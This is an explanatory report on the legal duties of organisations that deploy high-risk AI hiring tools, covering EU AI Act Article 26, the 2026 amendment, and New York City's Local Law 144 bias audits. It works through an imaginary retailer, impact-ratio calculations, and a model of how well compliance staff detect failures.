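# Deployer duties for high-risk AI, and whether company compliance functions can catch failures

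## Deployers, vendors and compliance functions

Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies increasingly rely on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that other companies built. Lawmakers in the European Union, New York City and elsewhere have responded with legal duties for the organisation that uses a system, whether or not the company that made it also has duties. An employer may have to monitor the system's results, for example, or keep a person in a position to overrule it. Such duties do little good unless somebody there can notice that a system is going wrong and has the standing to get it stopped. In most firms that job would fall to the compliance staff.

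An imaginary retailer with 60 shops and 2,000 employees receives about 30,000 job applications a year, far more than the six people in its human resources (HR) office can read. It therefore licenses an online tool that scores each application from 0 to 100. Recruiters start with the highest scores and rarely open a file below 60. Nobody at the retailer has ever built or tested an AI system. The company employs a lawyer, a compliance manager who mostly handles product safety, and a small internal audit team that spends its year auditing stock and cash.

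The company that built the tool is the vendor, and the retailer is the deployer. The EU AI Act uses the word "provider" for the vendor, and American laws mostly use "developer". The European Commission's *Article 3* page on the Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. This definition does not require technical skill, so the retailer became a deployer when it used the tool to score its first applicant.

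Its tool also serves a high-risk use, meaning one that the Act lists as needing special controls. The list, reproduced in the online collection *AI Act Documents*, includes systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Under the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, a ranking tool is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. Software that only schedules interviews, or confirms that an applicant holds a professional licence, is not covered by the high-risk rules. The retailer could easily buy all of these functions in one package, and someone would have to work out which functions the duties apply to. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

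Many firms are in the retailer's position. SHRM, an American association of HR professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 27% of respondents' organisations used AI in recruiting. (SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 people in the text and 1,722 in the method note.) Larger organisations were more likely to use AI somewhere in HR: 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees did, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

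Deployers and vendors each see only part of the system. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed the research and regulations on hiring tools in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. They concluded that deployers choose the vendor and settings but cannot inspect the algorithm, while vendors design the algorithm but see little of how it performs at each customer. Their review has no new data from firms, but it closely matches the retailer's position, since the retailer knows its applicants while the vendor knows the software.

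### The compliance function and the three lines

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005), defined a compliance function as the "staff carrying out compliance responsibilities" and let each bank decide where to place them. In the broad sense, the term also covers legal, risk and internal audit staff. The committee, an international body of bank supervisors, was stricter about independence. It wanted compliance staff to have a formal status, a head with overall responsibility, no conflicting duties, and access to the information and people they need. It also warned against tying their pay to the results of the business they check. Small banks could give compliance staff other work if they avoided conflicts of interest.

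The retailer's compliance manager meets few of these conditions. Product safety takes up most of the manager's week, and the licence may give the retailer no right to see the vendor's test results. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors would ask whether the retailer's compliance programme is well designed and "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively", allowing for the firm's size and industry. The law firm Covington (2024) reported that the September 2024 revision added expectations about how such programmes manage the risks of AI. However, prosecutors ask these questions during an investigation, usually after the harm has happened.

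Many organisations divide risk management into three "lines". The current version comes from a paper by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020), which updated it in 2024. The first line is the business unit that does the work and is responsible for the risks involved. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who advise, monitor and challenge the business unit. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

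The IIA places HR in the first line, though some people treat it as a second-line function because it supports the rest of the firm. The retailer's HR office chose the scoring tool and uses it every day, so it must manage the tool's risks, and the compliance manager's role is to question whether it does. The IIA describes second-line roles such as the compliance manager's as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, and accepts that one person may hold both first-line and second-line duties. Internal audit has more freedom because it answers to the board, but its staff must first put the tool on their audit plan.

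Two established roles come close to what the law now expects of the retailer's compliance manager. A data protection officer (DPO) is the independent adviser and monitor that EU data protection law requires some organisations to appoint. A bank's model validator tests and challenges the quantitative models the bank relies on, as part of model risk management. Both check technical processes that other people run, and sometimes have to give managers unwelcome findings.

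### What can go wrong at a deployer

Five kinds of failure matter most, and each leaves a different trace.

The tool may treat groups unequally. Suppose 30 of every 100 male applicants score above the retailer's cut-off, but only 21 of every 100 equally qualified women do. A recruiter reading one file at a time would not notice this difference. To find it, the firm needs to know which group each applicant belongs to and count results by group. The vendor's software may not be the only cause. EU legislators acknowledged in their 2026 regulation that harmful bias can also result from what deployers do, and the retailer could create it by raising the cut-off or adding a filter for distance from the shop. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe how a program that extracts data from résumés might show no bias by itself and still contribute to discrimination once a firm combines it with a particular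 ranking algorithm and threshold.

A tool can also be inaccurate for everyone. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, wrote 210 résumés for 14 job roles, each with a known pattern of qualifications, and asked four large language models to judge them in six ways. When the models compared two résumés, presentation order significantly changed which one won. Numerical scores generally tracked real differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. The researchers found little or no bias when they varied names associated with race, ethnicity or caste, but earlier audits they review found racial and gender gaps in other models, so this result does not show that such tools are unbiased in general. A firm that tests only for group bias could still approve a tool that chooses badly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screeners, makes the same point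 and urges firms to demand evidence of both fairness and competence before deployment. The retailer would have particular trouble judging competence because it sees only how the people it hired perform, not how those it rejected would have done.

The system's performance may decline after conditions change, for example if the retailer expands into a region with a different labour market or applicants start using chatbots to write their applications. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that vendors and employers also continually update parsers, retrain algorithms and adjust thresholds, while regulators write rules as if the system were fixed and a yearly audit could capture it. A firm can detect this kind of failure only by comparing current results with earlier ones, which it cannot do if it recorded no results at the start.

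A deployer may also use a tool outside its intended purpose. Under the AI Act, the vendor defines that purpose, including the context and conditions of use, in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If the retailer bought the tool to screen sales assistants and a regional manager begins using it to choose warehouse supervisors, the software runs as before and raises no alarm. To catch the problem, someone has to know both what the vendor's instructions allow and what the regional manager is doing.

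Finally, staff may defer to the output. Human oversight means that a person reviews what the system produces and has the power to disregard or override it, but a recruiter with 400 files to clear by Friday may just follow the score. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers came forward voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them. If volunteers are more careful than average, the problem is more common among other employers. Deference is hard to prove from a firm's own records, since a recruiter who almost never overrides the tool might not be checking its output or might be agreeing with a good tool.

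### The detection chain

To catch any of these failures, a deployer has to get through five steps:

1. Know that the tool is in use, and for what.
2. Test it, or obtain a test that fits the firm's own applicants.
3. Recognise the problem in the results.
4. Escalate it to someone with authority.
5. Act on it, by changing the settings, suspending the tool or reopening past decisions.

The first four each show early signs of trouble. On knowing, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) highlighted from the ICO's work that many employers do not acknowledge that they make automated decisions. On testing, 56% of the HR professionals in SHRM's survey said that they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments. Measuring success is different from measuring harm, but a firm that has not checked whether a tool works has probably not checked whether it harms anyone. On recognising, *Fairness Is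 Not Enough* cites an experiment in which about 60% of the participants who saw a biased hiring algorithm missed the bias even after a prompt to look for it, though trained auditors might do better. On escalating, the interviewees in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) described compliance teams cut off from daily operations, and departments that wanted another department to take responsibility for AI compliance.

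Action is the step where the retailer has real, if blunt, power. It cannot repair the vendor's algorithm, but it can lower the cut-off, have people read a sample of low-scoring files, press the vendor for a fix or cancel the licence. Each of these takes money or time.

A firm catches a failure only if it succeeds at all five steps. If the steps are independent and it succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it would catch about a third of failures (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even though it looks fairly competent at each step.

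| Chance of success at each step | Chance of catching the failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

Perfecting a single step raises the chance of catching a failure only modestly. If the retailer perfected its testing but left the other four steps at 80%, the chance would rise from 33% to 41%. A single very weak step can make the firm miss most failures. With four steps at 95% and one at 20%, it would catch about one in six.

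In practice, the steps are not independent. If 20 of 100 firms fail at each step, 80 catch the problem when the same 20 fail every time, and none do when a different 20 fail at each step. The figure of 33 lies between these extremes. Money and good management probably help with all five steps, which would push the true average above 33 and concentrate the misses in thinly staffed firms such as the retailer. Dependence can also lower the average, as when a clean report from the vendor makes staff less alert to a problem in front of them.

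Repeated checks improve the odds of catching a failure only if something changes between them. If a firm ran through the whole chain every quarter, with an independent 33% chance of catching a lasting failure each time, it would catch the failure within a year about 80% of the time. But a tool missing from the firm's list in January will probably still be missing in April, after the retailer has scored another 7,500 applications.

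The question is whether compliance staff in ordinary firms can complete all five steps of the chain often enough for lawmakers to rely on them. No single kind of evidence covers every step. Field checks of employers and agencies in New York are mainly evidence about knowing and testing, as are hospitals' own trials of purchased prediction tools. Surveys and inspections of DPOs are evidence about escalation, bank records about testing and action, and experiments with auditors and human reviewers about recognition. Case reports of failures that came to light can show which step failed and who outside the firm noticed first.

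## What EU law requires of deployers

The retailer's duties under the EU AI Act depend on what its software is for. Point 4 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, deals with employment. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including the retailer's scoring tool. Point 4(b) covers software for managing existing staff, including software used to make decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or monitor performance.

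### Which employment tools are high-risk

The retailer may own a second high-risk system that nobody in the firm thinks of as AI, such as a scheduling program that shop managers might see only as a rota. The European Commission gives the example of a program at a retail or logistics company that ranks workers on punctuality, missed shifts and managers' ratings, and gives the most important shifts to the highest-ranked. Lower-ranked workers may get fewer shifts and lower pay.

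The Commission also classifies software as high-risk if it chooses which social media users see a job advertisement, because it affects who can learn of a vacancy. It classifies background checks that sort applicants into low, medium and high risk the same way. Programs that allocate desks or track the firm's general reputation as an employer are not high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald noted in *Employment Spotlight* that the Commission includes freelancers, platform workers and other self-employed people, so the retailer could not avoid point 4 by taking on its Christmas staff as contractors.

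These examples come from draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, after missing its 2 February deadline (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The guidelines explain only which systems are high-risk. Guidance on complying with the duties will follow. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the target for a final version is the end of 2026, and the draft is not binding but will influence how national authorities read the Act.

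### The vendor's exemption

A tool on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) lets the vendor exempt a tool that does any one of four limited things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
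- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The vendor decides for itself whether its tool qualifies for an exemption, but it must document its reasoning and register the tool in an EU database. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a valid exemption removes the deployer's high-risk duties as well as the vendor's.

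The retailer's scoring tool should not qualify for the exemption. The draft guidelines treat scoring and ranking as more than a narrow procedural task, and Article 6(3) excludes any listed system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal aspects such as their likely performance at work. A vendor cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring a human to review the output, or by splitting a product into modules that look harmless separately if their joint output influences the decision. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many vendors expect.

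A vendor could still wrongly exempt a résumé program on the grounds that it "only organises" applications, when it also moves those it rates less useful to the bottom. The retailer would then believe that it had no duties. The draft guidelines encourage deployers to look the tool up in the EU database, which would at least show that the vendor had used the exemption. However, the 2026 amendment removed the vendor's summary of its grounds from the database entry, so the compliance manager would have to ask the vendor for them. The market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can request the full assessment. It can also reclassify the tool and fine a vendor that misclassified it to get around the rules.

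The exemption can also cover software that a firm buys to check its own hiring. According to the European Commission, a program that looks for bias in past hiring decisions is exempt if it uses anonymised data and does not assess individual recruiters. A program that compares recruiters' decisions with past patterns and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics is profiling them, so it is high-risk. The retailer could therefore search its old decisions for a gap between men and women fairly freely, but it would take on a second set of duties if it used AI to profile the recruiters who might be deferring to the tool.

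### Article 26, duty by duty

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists most of a deployer's duties. The first requires the retailer to take technical and organisational measures to use the tool according to the vendor's instructions. Article 13 requires the vendor to write those instructions and to cover the tool's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. The regional manager who used the tool to choose warehouse supervisors would put the retailer in breach, however good the results. To prevent this, someone has to read the instructions and either turn them into rules that regional managers know about or restrict the tool to approved job categories. A compliance manager who handles product safety probably has some practice at this.

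**Oversight.** The retailer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It may organise this as it likes. Article 26 does not specify a minimum number of overseers, a qualification or a time per file, and the overseer can be a recruiter who relies on the tool to get through the week's applications. An inspector might reasonably read "support" to include enough time to review the files properly. The duty rests on the assumption that a competent reviewer will correct biased output, which researchers have tested in experiments.

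**Input data.** To the extent that the retailer controls the data going into the tool, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. If the vendor designed the application form, the retailer controls little. But if the retailer uploads the records of its best current staff for the tool to match, and nearly all of them work in city-centre shops, it must make the data more representative. This is one of the few places where the Act makes deployers responsible for bias they introduce themselves. The duty covers only the input data, however, so a firm could meet it without looking at who gets an interview.

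**Monitoring.** The retailer must monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so its duty depends heavily on what the vendor wrote. If the instructions require a monthly comparison of pass rates for men and women, the retailer has to make one. If they only require checks for error messages and missing scores, the retailer could follow them faithfully and never learn that women pass its cut-off less often than equally qualified men. The vendor writes its instructions for all customers, without knowing this retailer's applicants or the distance filter that its HR office has added. It also has a commercial reason to keep the list of checks short, because customers prefer tools that create little work.

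**Suspension and reporting.** If the retailer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the tool and, without undue delay, inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the vendor first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so proven discrimination against women by the tool would probably qualify.

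This is the strongest duty in Article 26, and it corresponds to the last two steps of the detection chain, escalating a problem and acting on it. But it begins only once the firm has a reason for concern, and a firm that never counts its results by group is less likely to have one. If the retailer does count and finds a gap, it may have to switch off software that six HR staff rely on to handle about 2,500 applications a month, and report the matter to an authority. A cautious lawyer could conclude that it is safer not to count, though this is risky because a rejected applicant, a recruiter or the vendor could also alert the firm. Article 26 does little to reward a firm that looks for problems.

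**Logs.** Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the vendor runs the tool on its own servers, the retailer may hold no logs, though the vendor has a similar duty under Article 19. Six months of records would cover about 15,000 of the retailer's applications, enough to reveal a large difference between groups. The retailer would need older records to compare one Christmas hiring season with the last, which might show that the tool was getting worse.

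**Notice.** Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the workers it will affect. Deployers must also tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them, so the retailer has to tell its applicants about the scoring tool. Article 26 does not give applicants or workers the right to see test results or to be consulted before the purchase. Notice can still help detect failures, because an applicant who knows that software scored her can ask whether it treated her fairly. National law may go further, because member states may keep or adopt laws more favourable to workers, a rule included in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act.

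Some deployers have different obligations. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system if they find that it is missing from the EU database. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them under financial services law.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider and take on the vendor's duties. This happens if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the consolidated Act, including this article.

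For the retailer, this is most likely to happen without any engineering. Suppose a recruiter pastes applications into a general office chatbot and asks it to rank them. The vendor sold the chatbot for drafting and summarising, and the retailer has now given it a purpose on the Annex III list. The retailer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system and would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A firm that has never built an AI system could hardly do any of this.

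The European Union amended Article 25 in 2026 to spell out the help that the original vendor owes in such cases. The vendor must provide technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Chatbot vendors have a strong incentive to include that condition in their terms of use. The retailer would then have all of a provider's duties but little of the information needed to carry them out. Its best protection is to know what recruiters are doing with the chatbot, which it could not learn from the scoring tool's logs.

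### Impact assessments, explanations and fines

Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, the specific risks of harm and the arrangements for human oversight. They must also plan what to do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. They then report the results to the market surveillance authority.

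Most private employers do not have to carry out this assessment. The duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to assess a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, but the retailer could use the same tool without one. An ordinary private bank would have to assess its credit scoring system but not its hiring software.

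EU data protection law narrows this gap because it already requires an assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Automated scoring of job applicants would normally meet that test, and Article 26 requires deployers to use the vendor's information in the assessment. The assessment can cover discrimination, but the retailer would usually keep it in its own files. An authority would see it only on request or if the retailer reported that it could not bring a high risk under control.

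The 2026 amendment lets deployers that owe both assessments copy or cross-reference relevant parts of one in the other. It also requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire, including an automated tool. This will save time, but a firm that fills in much of the form by copying is unlikely to discover anything new.

Rejected applicants may have a right to an explanation under Article 86. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But individual explanations are a poor way to find group bias. Seventy women could each receive a plausible account of why they scored below 60 without learning that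 men with similar qualifications scored higher. Still, a run of requests might prompt the HR office to check its figures.

The starting date for this right is unclear. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. An employer could argue that it covers nothing yet, because the rules defining a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027.

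Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The 2026 amendment extended this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum fine of €3 million, down from €15 million. The retailer, with 2,000 employees, is too large to qualify. Article 99 does not list breaches of Articles 4, 27 and 86 among the offences that carry this maximum, so member states set the penalties for them.

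### Bias tests and independent staff

Article 26 does not require the retailer to test its own results for bias. Vendors must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but the people in that data may be quite different from the retailer's applicants. New York City, by contrast, requires employers that use certain hiring tools to obtain a yearly independent bias audit, which compares outcomes by sex and race or ethnicity.

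A new Article 4a, introduced in 2026, allows deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It "does not create any obligation" to do so. The retailer did not need this permission to compare men with women, because EU data protection law does not class sex as sensitive data, but it would need it to compare ethnic groups.

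The conditions are strict. The firm must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also limit access, record its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. No other party may receive or access the data, which seems to prevent the retailer from giving the records to the vendor or an outside auditor. Either would probably analyse them better than an internal audit team used to checking stock and cash. Lawyers may find a way around this, for example by treating an auditor who works on the retailer's instructions as part of the retailer. As it stands, a firm without a statistician is allowed to test for bias but may struggle to do so.

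The Act does not require an independent officer either. EU data protection law forbids organisations to dismiss a data protection officer for doing the job, but the person who oversees the scoring tool has no such protection and can report to the head of HR who chose it. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. That would help an overseer who went to the authorities, but not one who lost the role after overriding too many scores. The retailer could give its compliance manager a formal role and direct access to the board, as the Basel Committee recommended for banks, but the Act does not require this.

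### The 2026 amendment

The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Parliament and the member states adopted it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 the following July. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Union said it delayed them mainly because the technical standards that help vendors comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. As a result, compliance was costing companies more than expected.

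| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Permission to test for bias with sensitive data (Article 4a) | 27 July 2026 |
| Deployer duties for Annex III uses, including hiring (Articles 26 and 27) | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

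In November 2025, trade unions and digital rights groups called on the Commission to halt the package, which they saw as deregulation presented as simplification. The retailer's tool will score about 40,000 applications during the 16-month delay. The Commission's reasons for the delay are stronger for vendors than for deployers. The retailer does not need a European technical standard to name an overseer, keep logs or tell applicants about the tool. But it does need the vendor's instructions, which may contain little information about accuracy or risk until the vendor has to comply with the Act. The legislators could have brought in the simpler deployer duties first, but they delayed all the duties together.

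The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The relevant date is when the vendor first sold that type and model. If the vendor first sold the retailer's tool in 2025, a firm could license an unchanged copy in 2029 and still have none of the duties in Article 26.

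Sharma and Molamohammadi found that vendors continually update hiring software. Not every update is a significant design change, and the vendor is much better placed than the retailer to know which ones are. The compliance manager would need to ask the vendor after each major release whether the Act now applies. A contract could require the vendor to tell the retailer without being asked.

The amendment also weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which covers all AI systems and is one of the few parts of the Act that already bind the retailer. Companies previously had to make sure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators argued that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and especially burdened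 smaller ones.

From December 2027, Article 26 will separately require training for the people who oversee high-risk tools. The weaker wording therefore matters most for everyone else, such as a recruiter who pastes applications into a chatbot. Under the new wording, a retailer that ran a sensible course for its recruiters has probably done enough, even if that recruiter learned nothing.

The amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, with particular attention to smaller companies and local public authorities. Those guidelines could settle what counts as support for an overseer, or whether deployers should monitor outcomes by group even when the vendor's instructions don't mention this. They could not create a duty to carry out a bias audit, which would require new legislation.

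### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets stricter rules for one group of employers, digital labour platforms such as ride-hailing and food delivery companies, which use software to assign work, set pay and suspend accounts. Platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions on working conditions and equal treatment at least every two years, and must involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps, which may include changing the system or ending its use. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can ask for a written explanation and a review.

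The directive also protects overseers. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, give these people the authority to override automated decisions, and not dismiss or discipline them for using it. The retailer's overseers have no such protection under the AI Act, even though the shops' scheduling program may rank workers much as a delivery platform ranks its couriers.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments and does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a courier in a country that has missed the deadline would generally have to rely on existing national law, or on the parts of EU data protection law that already restrict fully automated decisions.

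## The New York City hiring audit law and other American rules

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using certain hiring software without a bias audit from the past year. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and it took effect in January 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) revised its draft rules twice after public comments, and enforcement began only on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page.

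### Which tools count

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers any "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT), which it defines as a process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The tool must also substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring or promotion.

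DCWP's rules narrow the definition in two ways. A computer must have chosen at least some of the inputs and their relative importance, so a filter that only applies a recruiter's own rule, such as "must hold a driving licence", does not count. And a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer does one of three things:

1. It relies solely on the output.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
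3. It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

Suppose the retailer opens an office in New York and uses its scoring tool to hire staff there. If recruiters reject applicants who score below 60 without opening their files, they rely solely on the score, so the law should cover the tool. But if HR wrote a policy giving equal weight to the score, work experience and availability, the tool would be outside the law on paper, even if recruiters carried on as before. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to report its decision to anyone. In the EU, a vendor that exempts its tool must at least register it.

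Screening counts even if a person makes the final choice, but the law covers only people who have applied for a specific job and employees whom the firm is considering for promotion. An employer needs no audit to use software that searches a database of résumés or invites people to apply. The law also does not cover software that sets pay, assigns shifts or selects people for dismissal, all of which can be high-risk uses in the EU. It applies if the job is at an office in the city at least part of the time, if it is a remote job attached to such an office, or if an employment agency in the city is using the tool.

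### The bias audit and the impact ratio

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors or keep an approved list. A vendor may commission an independent audit and share it with its customers, but the employer is responsible for ensuring a valid one exists.

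At a minimum, the auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If a tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the formula is:

**Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group**

If the tool passes 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, women have an impact ratio of 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. Men, the group with the higher pass rate, have a ratio of 1.

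The usual American benchmark for this number is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. They generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though such a ratio does not prove illegal discrimination. A ratio of 0.70 would be a warning sign, at least in a large enough sample, since chance can produce a low ratio in a small one.

Local Law 144 does not set a passing score. The City of New York's published answers to employers state that they do not have to respond to an audit's findings in any particular way. In one DCWP example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. Asian women therefore have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

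An employer that complies with the audit law might still be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law, and the city refers discrimination complaints to its Commission on Human Rights. The published audit could help a rejected applicant bring a case. It could also make an employer reluctant to decide that its tool counts as an automated employment decision tool (AEDT).

### The version for scored tools

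Many tools, including the retailer's, give each applicant a score instead of passing or rejecting them. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, the point that divides the higher-scoring half from the lower. A group's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who score above that median, and the formula becomes:

**Impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the scoring rate of the highest-scoring group**

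Imagine that 10 men and 10 women apply to the retailer and receive these scores:

- Men: 88, 81, 76, 70, 64, 47, 42, 38, 31, 25
- Women: 72, 63, 58, 55, 53, 48, 44, 39, 33, 27

The median of all 20 scores is 50.5, and five men and five women scored above it. But the retailer's recruiters rarely open a file with a score below 60, and only two of the women reached 60.

| Threshold | Men above it | Women above it | Women's impact ratio |
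|---|---|---|---|
| Median (50.5), as the city requires | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Recruiters' working cut-off (60) | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.40 |

The audit would report perfect equality between men and women, although men were two and a half times as likely to have their files read. The median shows only the result if the employer took forward the top half of its applicants. An employer with many applicants for each job usually takes forward far fewer than half.

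Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, showed that this can happen with much larger groups. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average score of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. The median ratio is 1 however much the spreads differ. With standard deviations of 6 and 14, about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second would score at least 60, so the first group's impact ratio at that cut-off would be about 0.2. At a cut-off of 40, the second group would have the lower ratio, about 0.8. Whether the tool disadvantages a group, and which group, depends on the employer's cut-off.

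The researchers also examined 10 scoring models from a recruitment company, using data on 77,460 candidates. The company used a cut-off of 50 out of 100 to make decisions. For each model, the researchers compared the ratios at that cut-off with the median ratios, once by gender and once by ethnicity. In three of the 20 comparisons, the company's cut-off produced a ratio below 0.8 for at least one group where the median version did not. The researchers had expected the two measures to give similar results. The data came from one company, so the share may differ elsewhere.

 

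The researchers, who worked at the London company Holistic AI, proposed two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other measures the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. An employer that already knows its cut-off could more simply ask the auditor to calculate the ratio there as well. DCWP's rules allow this because they set only minimum requirements, but someone at the retailer would have to know that the standard audit leaves it out.

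### Whose data the audit may use

An audit should normally use historical data, meaning records of how employers have used the tool. The data can come from several employers, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. In its first year using the tool, the retailer could therefore rely on an audit that includes no data on its own applicants.

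Pooled audit data can hide a problem at the retailer even when the retailer contributes its own records. Suppose the retailer supplies records for 500 men and 500 women, and the tool passes 30% of the men and 21% of the women. Other customers supply records for 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the tool passes 40% of each. Women's impact ratio is 0.99 in the pool but 0.70 at the retailer. The audit could be accurate about the product and still give the compliance manager almost no information about the retailer's own hiring.

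An auditor may use test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set standards for test data. The published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from.

Auditors may not infer applicants' race or sex from their names or with software. This avoids one source of error, but the audit then depends on applicants choosing to answer demographic questions. The auditor must report how many people are missing from the calculation, and may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data.

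### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, or link to one there. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratios. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool, and keep all of this online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

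The employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool on them. The notice must list the qualifications or characteristics that the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough, so the retailer could post a single notice and start scoring applicants 10 business days later. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation under other laws, if available. But the rules do not require the employer to offer an alternative process, so an applicant who objects to the tool may have to withdraw.

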